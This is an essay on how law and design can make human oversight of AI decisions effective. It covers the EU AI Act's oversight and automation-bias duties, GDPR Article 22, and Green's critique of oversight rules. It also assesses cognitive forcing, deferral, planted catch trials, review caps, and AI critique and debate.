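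### Two people to confirm a face

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example with live face recognition. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that fixes an amount of human work for each output, although it sets no minimum time for each person's check.

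Suppose each person accepts 90% of correct matches and 50% of wrong ones. If they judge independently, 81% of the correct matches and 25% of the wrong ones pass both reviews. Compared with a single reviewer, the rule halves the wrong matches that get through, but it takes up to twice as much staff time and rejects nine more of every hundred correct matches. The protection is weaker if both people see the same two pictures and the same resemblance misleads them.

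A double check is also weaker if the second person knows what the first decided. In the experiment by Howard and his colleagues, volunteers required less resemblance to declare a match when they saw that someone else had already declared one. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says that one person can review the other's decision, or both can decide without knowing what the other thinks. The second arrangement fits the word "separately" better, but the clause does not explicitly require it.

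The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are likely to be among the main users of remote identification, so the protection the rule gives will depend heavily on how often governments use this exception.

A separate rule in Article 26 covers police searches of stored images. Police may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the search result. A similar rule in Detroit did not protect Porcha Woodruff, because the police could also point to a photo line-up. Article 26 does not specify how independent of the search result any additional evidence must be.

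### When a human decision counts as automated

An older EU rule on human involvement, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented.

European regulators have rejected a literal reading of the rule, which would let a company avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". Green quotes guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The UK's data protection regulator, interpreting the same article, also concluded that rubber-stamping a decision does not exempt it from the rule.

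Green finds three common elements in official descriptions of meaningful involvement. The reviewer must be competent and authorised to disagree, understand how the system works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Nobody can weigh a whole file in 36 seconds, so a regulator could use the third element to object to an impossible caseload under Article 22, although the article does not mention time.

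Under the same guidance, regulators should treat decisions as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The agreement rate is a poor test, because a reviewer who rarely disagrees may still catch most errors, as in the earlier model. A company worried about its rate could also tell staff to reject a few outputs at random, which would lower the rate but make the decisions worse.

The Court of Justice of the European Union used a different test in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that lenders use to judge whether a customer is likely to repay. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this can be so even when a person at the lender has real power to decide otherwise.

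Under this test, it does not matter whether the lender's employee followed the score because she was busy, could not evaluate it or trusted it. A court only has to establish how much the score influenced the result. Even that is difficult without knowing what the employee would have decided without the score, as the Dane County trial showed.

The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer whose supervisors are trained and know about automation bias could satisfy the Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

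Where the law permits an automated decision, the person affected can often ask for a human to reconsider it. Green objects that this leaves people to seek help after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. But review on request does make the reviewer's job more manageable, because she sees only the contested cases and the person complaining may give her information the system did not have.

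### How to prove that someone was aware

Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, believe that the automation-bias clause is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause requires providers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

The clause puts the duty on the provider, which has less control over automation bias than the deployer. A provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law gives deployers a matching duty, because the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include whatever supervisors need to guard against the bias. They consider this reading plausible but not certain, since Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

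Providers may simply add a warning to the manual. The experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača suggests this would achieve little, since warnings about COMPAS did not improve bail decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone would not satisfy the law either. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so they think an authority must assess whether a measure made people aware, not only whether the provider took it.

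That would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind. An authority could treat evidence of automation bias as evidence that the provider had failed to raise awareness, but one wrong approval does not establish bias, since careful people also make mistakes. Researchers could test a particular workplace experimentally, at considerable cost. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only practical method for now. An expert could examine what supervisors had learned about automation bias and check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention.

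People sometimes disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider defines hiring as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. A supervisor could reasonably consider the result fair. If she accepts it, nobody can tell from the numbers whether she used her own judgement or deferred to the system.

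A supervisor can also reject too many outputs. Because the clause addresses only over-reliance, a provider might design a system that encourages people to override it, which would be safer for the provider if an authority investigated. Rejecting correct outputs would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have accepted this harm to protect human autonomy. The bail research by Angelova and her colleagues suggests that the harm could be large.

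Technical standards could make the duty more precise. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with experiments that take far more resources but measure whether oversight works. An authority can use a checklist to confirm that a deployer has trained its staff, and an experiment to measure how many errors the staff catch.

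### Green's case against oversight rules

Green objects to relying on human oversight at all. His 2022 article examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms, including the 2021 draft of the AI Act. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 relied on human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. He argued that all three types of policy depend on people overseeing algorithms, which research suggests they cannot do reliably.

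He reasons, much as Bainbridge does, that governments ask staff to find mistakes made by an algorithm that predicts better than they do. This is mainly a problem of knowledge, so giving staff more time would not solve it.

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed systems acceptable. Critics of an algorithm may drop their objections once they hear that a person makes the final decision. His example is the Austrian employment service, which praised the precision of an algorithm for deciding what help jobseekers should get. When the public became concerned, the service described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" that staff would review.

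An exemption in the AI Act supports his concern. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that, under certain conditions, a provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. One condition covers systems not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". No authority has to approve this decision before the system goes on sale. A provider can therefore escape the duty to make human oversight effective by assuming that people will review the output properly.

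Oversight rules also affect who gets the blame. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed the investigation rather than the face-recognition software. Green argues that the chief and the software companies were more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to introduce an unreliable system. Disciplining the detectives, who did neglect simple checks, does not make the software more accurate or give other detectives better training.

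Green would require government agencies to produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using one, and he would ban some uses, such as face recognition by police, however good the oversight. For other uses, how much an agency could rely on the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgement the decision requires. The agency could rely mostly on a trustworthy algorithm when the decision requires little judgement. People should decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision requires a lot of judgement. In the remaining cases they should also decide alone, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

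Any agency that wanted to combine people and algorithms would have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. It would have to publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used the algorithm.

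This would move part of the checking to a stage where people have enough time for it. A council can spend weeks on one system, whereas a caseworker may have to judge hundreds of its outputs in a day. But the tests would have to reproduce the caseworker's workload, because officials who catch most errors with ten minutes per case might catch few with 36 seconds.

Green's default of leaving decisions to people is harder to defend, because unaided people also make many mistakes. The evidence against oversight is also mixed, and Green acknowledges the more reassuring study of Allegheny County's screeners. He leaves open how much oversight could improve with better training and design. If it can improve enough, his argument supports stricter rules on oversight more than it supports abandoning oversight.

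### The Supervisor's guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its September 2025 guidance offers practical advice and expressly does not interpret the law. Like Green, the EDPS warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself prevent harm, and that nobody should use oversight to justify a defective system.

When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the decisions are automated and to set up oversight accordingly. This advice resembles the Court's approach in SCHUFA but is not a legal test.

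The guidance adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Supervisors need a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit the role. Time is not one of the four, but the EDPS separately tells organisations to give supervisors enough of it and not to overload them. It also wants external auditors to check whether supervisors have enough time to intervene.

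Poland's employment service shows how several of these conditions can fail together. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined what support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes, and where changes were prohibited, lighter caseloads would not have helped.

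From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme used automated comparisons of income records to claim money back from people on welfare. Staff were supposed to review the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Such targets shorten the time for each case and discourage staff from using the time they have.

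The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests checking a sample of decisions when a system makes too many to review them all, with closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence in its output is low. It acknowledges that the decisions have usually taken effect before anyone examines them, and that people whose cases are not sampled may never learn of an error.

### Can the law require enough time?

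The AI Act is easier to defend if "effective" oversight includes reviewers' working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard and list workload among the things deployers control. Article 26 also requires "necessary support". On this reading, an employer breaks the law if it gives a competent, well-trained reviewer ten times as many cases as she can check.

The employer in the earlier example would need ten reviewers instead of one for its 700 daily decisions. Such a shortage would be much easier to prove than automation bias, because an inspector would not have to establish what the reviewer was thinking. Deployers must keep a system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. If the logs record when the reviewer approved each decision, an inspector could see that she averaged 36 seconds per decision.

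Providers could make the duty more specific. Article 14 allows them to specify oversight measures for the deployer, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore set a limit of 70 cases per reviewer per day. But it would have little commercial reason to, because the limit would make its product more expensive to use than a competitor's. A technical standard that applied to all providers would remove that disadvantage.

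A deployer could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources, and that the abilities Article 14 requires need only be "appropriate and proportionate". That freedom may cover how the deployer arranges oversight, but it probably does not allow the deployer to provide too few resources for the oversight to work. It is uncertain whether a court would require ten reviewers where a deployer had used one to save money, and no court can apply the postponed duties to a deployer before December 2027.

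Even a generous reading would mainly address the shortage of time, not the lack of knowledge. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that a law can guarantee that people are able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. It recommends that people who supervise AI practise their work regularly without it, as pilots do with the autopilot off. An authority could treat such practice as part of the "necessary competence" in Article 26, but practice also takes staff time. An employer that could not afford this practice or the ten reviewers would have to make each check quicker or reduce the number of outputs that need one.

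## Designs that reduce what the supervisor has to check

The reviewer in the earlier example has 420 minutes a day for 700 decisions, and a careful check takes her 6 minutes. Without more staff, she will catch more errors only if fewer decisions need her attention, each check takes less time, or each check finds more of what is wrong. Designers have proposed ways to do all three, but most take time, cost money or slow the system down.

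### Giving the machine a whole sub-task

Zerilli and his colleagues doubt that people can stay alert while monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, so they propose splitting a decision into parts and automating only the parts a machine does reliably better than a person. At a border, for example, a machine can verify passports while customs officers look for drugs. The officers don't check the machine's part, and often don't need to know its result, so they have nothing to defer to.

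Their main example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents. It receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Staff used to process every claim by hand. A system planned for 2018 would check that a claim was complete, sort it by type of accident and use 12 million past claims to estimate how likely it was that the corporation should accept it. The system would accept the claim if the estimate was high enough or the case simple enough, and staff would handle the rest. For example, someone who needed a cut stitched would get an immediate answer, while staff would read a claim involving several severe injuries.

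The system cannot refuse a claim, so a person makes every refusal, which is about 80,000 a year if the corporation turns down 4% of claims. The system can still accept claims it should not, but these errors cost the corporation money and do not leave an injured person without treatment. Staff never see the claims the system accepts, so the corporation would have to re-examine a sample of them to estimate how many were accepted wrongly.

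When the stakes are high, Zerilli and his colleagues want the machine to make considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert, and few systems meet that standard. They thought some diagnostic software was getting close, such as a program that detects Alzheimer's disease with over 80% accuracy up to a decade before the first symptoms. That may be better than any specialist can do, but it could still mean a wrong answer for nearly one person in five.

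Many decisions are also hard to divide between a person and a machine. A bail judge cannot delegate the prediction and keep the rest, because whether to release a defendant depends largely on what the defendant is likely to do. Zerilli and his colleagues accept that risk scores may be useful here even though they are far from perfect, but the score then addresses the same question as the judge, who must again decide how much to trust it.

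### Making people think before they accept

If a person has to look at an AI's answer, designers can at least use "cognitive forcing" to make her think before accepting it, for example by hiding the answer until she has given her own. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

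| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI did much better still. Across all the meals, forcing made no real difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply people got about 72% of the others right when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. People in the forcing conditions caught more bad advice but used less of the good advice. A supervisor might accept that trade-off if a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction.

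The reviewer might not have time to wait, however. A 30-second wait on each of 700 decisions would take 350 of her 420 minutes. She could study the file while she waited, but she would have only 6 seconds left for each decision once the output appeared.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The participants had learned that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants had to answer before they saw the AI's classification.

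On the last ten recordings, the participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's initial answers were no worse than at the start of the experiment, so they had formed sound judgements and then abandoned some of them. Lack of time does not explain this, because they could replay each recording as often as they liked. Before the researchers asked directly, only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable.

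Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves sooner than the AI, since their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the system. An exploratory analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) fits this explanation. When people disagreed with an AI, those who had been more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch. Having supervisors form their own opinion does little good if they abandon it when the AI disagrees. But the diagnosis experiment was small, and its last ten recordings also came with pictures that did not match the sound, which may have confused participants in other ways.

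Forcing has also failed elsewhere, and it may give the least help to the people who need it most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people who do enjoy it benefited more from forcing.

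Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer outputs. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people first answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both, and some neither. People asked about assumptions accepted flawed drafts less often than those asked about changed steps, but not significantly less often than those asked no questions. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, so an employer who relied on staff preferences might choose the wrong design.

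In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the assumption questions appear to make people less accurate. That analysis also reverses which tasks people found hard, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that forcing works better than leaving people alone.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction only at strategic points, which would take much less time than interrupting every decision. They also want employers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise their own fatigue.

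Warnings take less effort than forcing. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments set in a medical context in which warnings led people to adopt less of an AI's bias, although similar warnings about COMPAS had not improved bail decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Such expectations can go out of date. In the heart-sound experiment, the 96% figure came from the system's validation, and nobody told the participants when the AI got worse.

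### Making an answer cheaper to check

Forcing adds to the supervisor's work, whereas a good explanation should reduce it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argued that explanations had so often failed to reduce over-reliance because earlier experiments mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, and both took a fair amount. A person then saves no effort by checking the explanation, so she might as well accept the answer.

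*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. Finding the way through a maze, for example, may take several minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall. A paragraph on why the AI prefers the left-hand path would not help, because the reader would have to solve the maze to evaluate it.

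This may explain why written rationales did not help the evaluators who screened applications for MIT Solve. An evaluator given a rationale for rejecting an application still has to read the application to know whether the rationale is sound. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect on how often tutors and members of the public accepted an AI's wrong suggestions. Highlighting shows people where to look, but it does not necessarily make it easier to tell whether the AI has understood the passage.

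Some designs make it easier to check an answer in parts. *AI Watchdog* describes a tool that divides a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions, which users can inspect and edit. The tool improved users' ability to verify and steer the AI's work. A benefits system could link each reason for a refusal to the line in the file it relies on.

If such links cut the reviewer's careful check from 6 minutes to 2, she could check 210 of the 700 decisions instead of 70, and her share of errors caught would rise from 8% to 24%. This assumes that the shorter check still detects 80% of the errors in the decisions she checks. If she only confirms that the quoted line exists, she will miss the error in a refusal that quotes one line correctly but ignores another that contradicts it. If her detection rate fell to 25%, she would catch 7.5% of all errors, slightly less than before. In the dermatology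 experiment, physicians often gave up a right answer when a cited source seemed to support the wrong one, so this risk should be taken seriously.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

So far the reviewer has checked decisions at random. The simplest alternative is to send her the cases the system is least confident about. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, traces this idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. If the 70 least certain decisions each day contain 9 of the system's 14 errors, she will catch about 7 errors instead of one. She will also find an error about once an hour, which should help her stay alert.

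But the system may be unsure about cases that she cannot judge either. A group led by David Madras pointed this out in 2018 and proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also learns where people do better than it does. Suppose the 700 decisions fall into three groups:

| Type of case | Cases per day | System's errors | Errors caught if she spends the day on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegible scans, where the system is least confident | 70 | 7 | 0 |
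| Foreign payslips, where it is fairly confident | 70 | 5 | 4 |
| Everything else, where it is very confident | 560 | 2 | 0.2 |

The machine is least certain about the cases with illegible scans, but the supervisor can't read those scans any better than it can. Sending her those cases therefore catches no errors, and even a random sample would do better. She should get the payslips instead, and applicants with illegible scans should be asked for a clearer copy.

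Learning to defer is hard to use in practice. Leitão, a researcher at Feedzai, points out that the method requires every reviewer's decision on every training case, while in a real office usually only one person handles each case. The method also doesn't account for how much work people can do. If one reviewer is better than her colleagues at everything, it would send her each case as it arrived until her day was full, even though her time should go to the cases her colleagues are most likely to get wrong. And because the system specialises in the cases it keeps, it may do badly on the others if several reviewers are ill and it has to take their work back.

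The employer has to consider how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose letting AI decide routine, low-risk matters alone, requiring supervision for moderate risks and leaving the final decision to people when the risk is high. This is a sensible starting point, but an office may have more high-risk cases than its staff can read. Turan's simulated reviewer did best when the software held back some of the requests for approval.

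Selecting cases for review by the system's own confidence will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. In the example, two people a day get a wrong decision that nobody is likely to review. The employer could reserve 10 of the 70 daily checks for a random sample of the very confident group. At the current error rate, those checks would find one error about every 35 working days, and the supervisor would catch about 0.6 fewer payslip errors a day. That looks like a poor trade, but if a redesigned form made the system wrong in 10% of its very confident cases, the same ten checks would find about one error a day.

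### Planting errors on purpose

An employer can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. Zerilli and his colleagues call these planted errors "catch trials" and consider them particularly promising, though in need of more research. They think catch trials work by covertly making a reliable system less reliable, because people watch an unreliable system more closely.

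Suppose the software plants 4 false decisions among the 70 the reviewer checks each day. If she catches 56 of the 80 planted over 20 working days, her detection rate is about 70%, give or take 10 percentage points. Checking them takes her 24 minutes a day, or about 6% of her capacity. The software must also cancel any planted decision that she approves, or a real person may lose a benefit because of a test.

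Planting errors lets the employer learn d, the chance that a check detects an error, which can't be worked out from the override rate or the number of errors a reviewer finds. But the figure applies only to errors like the planted ones. If the designers plant wrong dates and missing signatures, reviewers will learn to look for those, and their score will be weak evidence of whether they would notice that the system had misread a medical report. Designers could plant past mistakes that were discovered on appeal, but that sample would include only mistakes someone has already found.

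Planted errors may not keep people alert unless someone tells them what they missed. In the heart-sound experiment, 20 of the AI's 40 outputs were wrong, a far higher share than an employer would plant, and most participants never noticed the decline. In the puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave, people rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they had both payment and immediate feedback. Planted errors make such feedback possible at work, because the right answer is already recorded and the software can show it to the reviewer right after her decision. Holding people accountable may help too. Zerilli and his colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka and her co-authors that found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, although a later review considered that result inconclusive.

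### Slowing the machine down

The most direct way to fit the work to the reviewer is to produce less of it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses the same arithmetic as the review budget but lets the reviewers' load grow each year. If the load grows by 30% a year, an institution that doubles its staff once gains only 2.6 years before the load overtakes it again, whereas slowing the growth gains much more time.

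Naito is mainly concerned with patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to write. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI drafting. Naito proposes capping the hours reviewers work each week and scoring submissions by features a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. Anyone who submitted too much, or something too complex, would have to wait before each extra submission could join the queue. In his simulation, these measures delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but he assumed the growth rates instead of measuring them.

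He also cites unusually direct evidence that shorter reviews are worse. When promotion gave patent examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and approved more, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The examiners were not checking a machine's output, so the extra approvals can be explained without trust in a machine. Promotion may change other things about an examiner's job, but the result fits the idea that people with too little time approve more.

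The economic objection to a cap is that people buy the machine for its speed. If the reviewer's employer limits the system to the 70 decisions a day she can check, 630 cases are left over each day, and the backlog reaches 3,150 after a five-day week. The system would have decided about 617 of each day's 630 correctly, so the cap mostly delays good decisions, and the delay grows with the backlog. A competitor without a cap would be faster and cheaper. For a benefit claimant who needs the money for rent, a late approval may be almost as bad as a wrongful refusal.

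Naito replies that an overloaded institution already rations review invisibly, by reading everything less carefully. With a cap, people can at least see the queue and argue about it. This reply is strongest where errors are severe or irreversible, and he restricts his proposal to such fields. A software company can undo a bad change to a website, so it may reasonably prefer speed. An agent that can delete a database is a better candidate for a forced pause, because a few seconds' delay is minor compared with losing the data.

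### Using AI to check AI

A supervisor who can't keep up with one AI system could use another to help. In the simplest version, called critique, a second model reads the output and points out possible faults. The supervisor then only has to judge whether each one is real, which should be easier than finding it.

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more faults than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many faults as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

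Suppose a critic reads all 700 of the day's decisions and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The reviewer gets about 47 flagged cases, of which about 13 are real errors. She has time to check all 47 carefully, and at her usual detection rate she catches about 10 of the 14 errors instead of one. If she overturns every flagged decision without reading it, she corrects nearly 13 errors but also reverses about 34 correct decisions.

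Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge may know far less than either system, but if one makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it and can narrow the argument to a single point that the judge can check. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

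Experiments with human judges have given debate some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges to answer questions about a story they had not read. Human experts who had read it argued for the answers and could show the judge short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help.

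The story contained the answer to each question, and the judge could check the debaters' claims against quotations from it. Debaters arguing about whether a defendant will commit another crime have no such text to quote. A debate also takes longer to read than a recommendation, so it suits a few important questions better than 700 routine ones.

The person may also defer to the assistant. Naito objects that a verifier that can make mistakes needs verification itself, and that someone who approves its verdict without reading it is certifying work she has not reviewed. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as automated reviews became common. Debate offers some protection because a judge cannot defer to both AIs when they disagree, though she may still side with the better speaker. Critique offers less, because a reviewer may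 assume a case is fine when the critic raises no problem.

The critic may also share the first system's blind spots, especially if both come from the same model, or it may defer to the first system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that look for security holes in code rely too much on another program's assurances, and tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including making the model commit to an answer first. If the critic in the example caught only 30% of the errors, the reviewer would find about 3 of the 14. An employer could measure how many errors the critic catches by planting some in the decisions it reads. The employer could also plant false criticisms and count how many correct decisions the reviewer reverses, to find out whether she is checking the critic.
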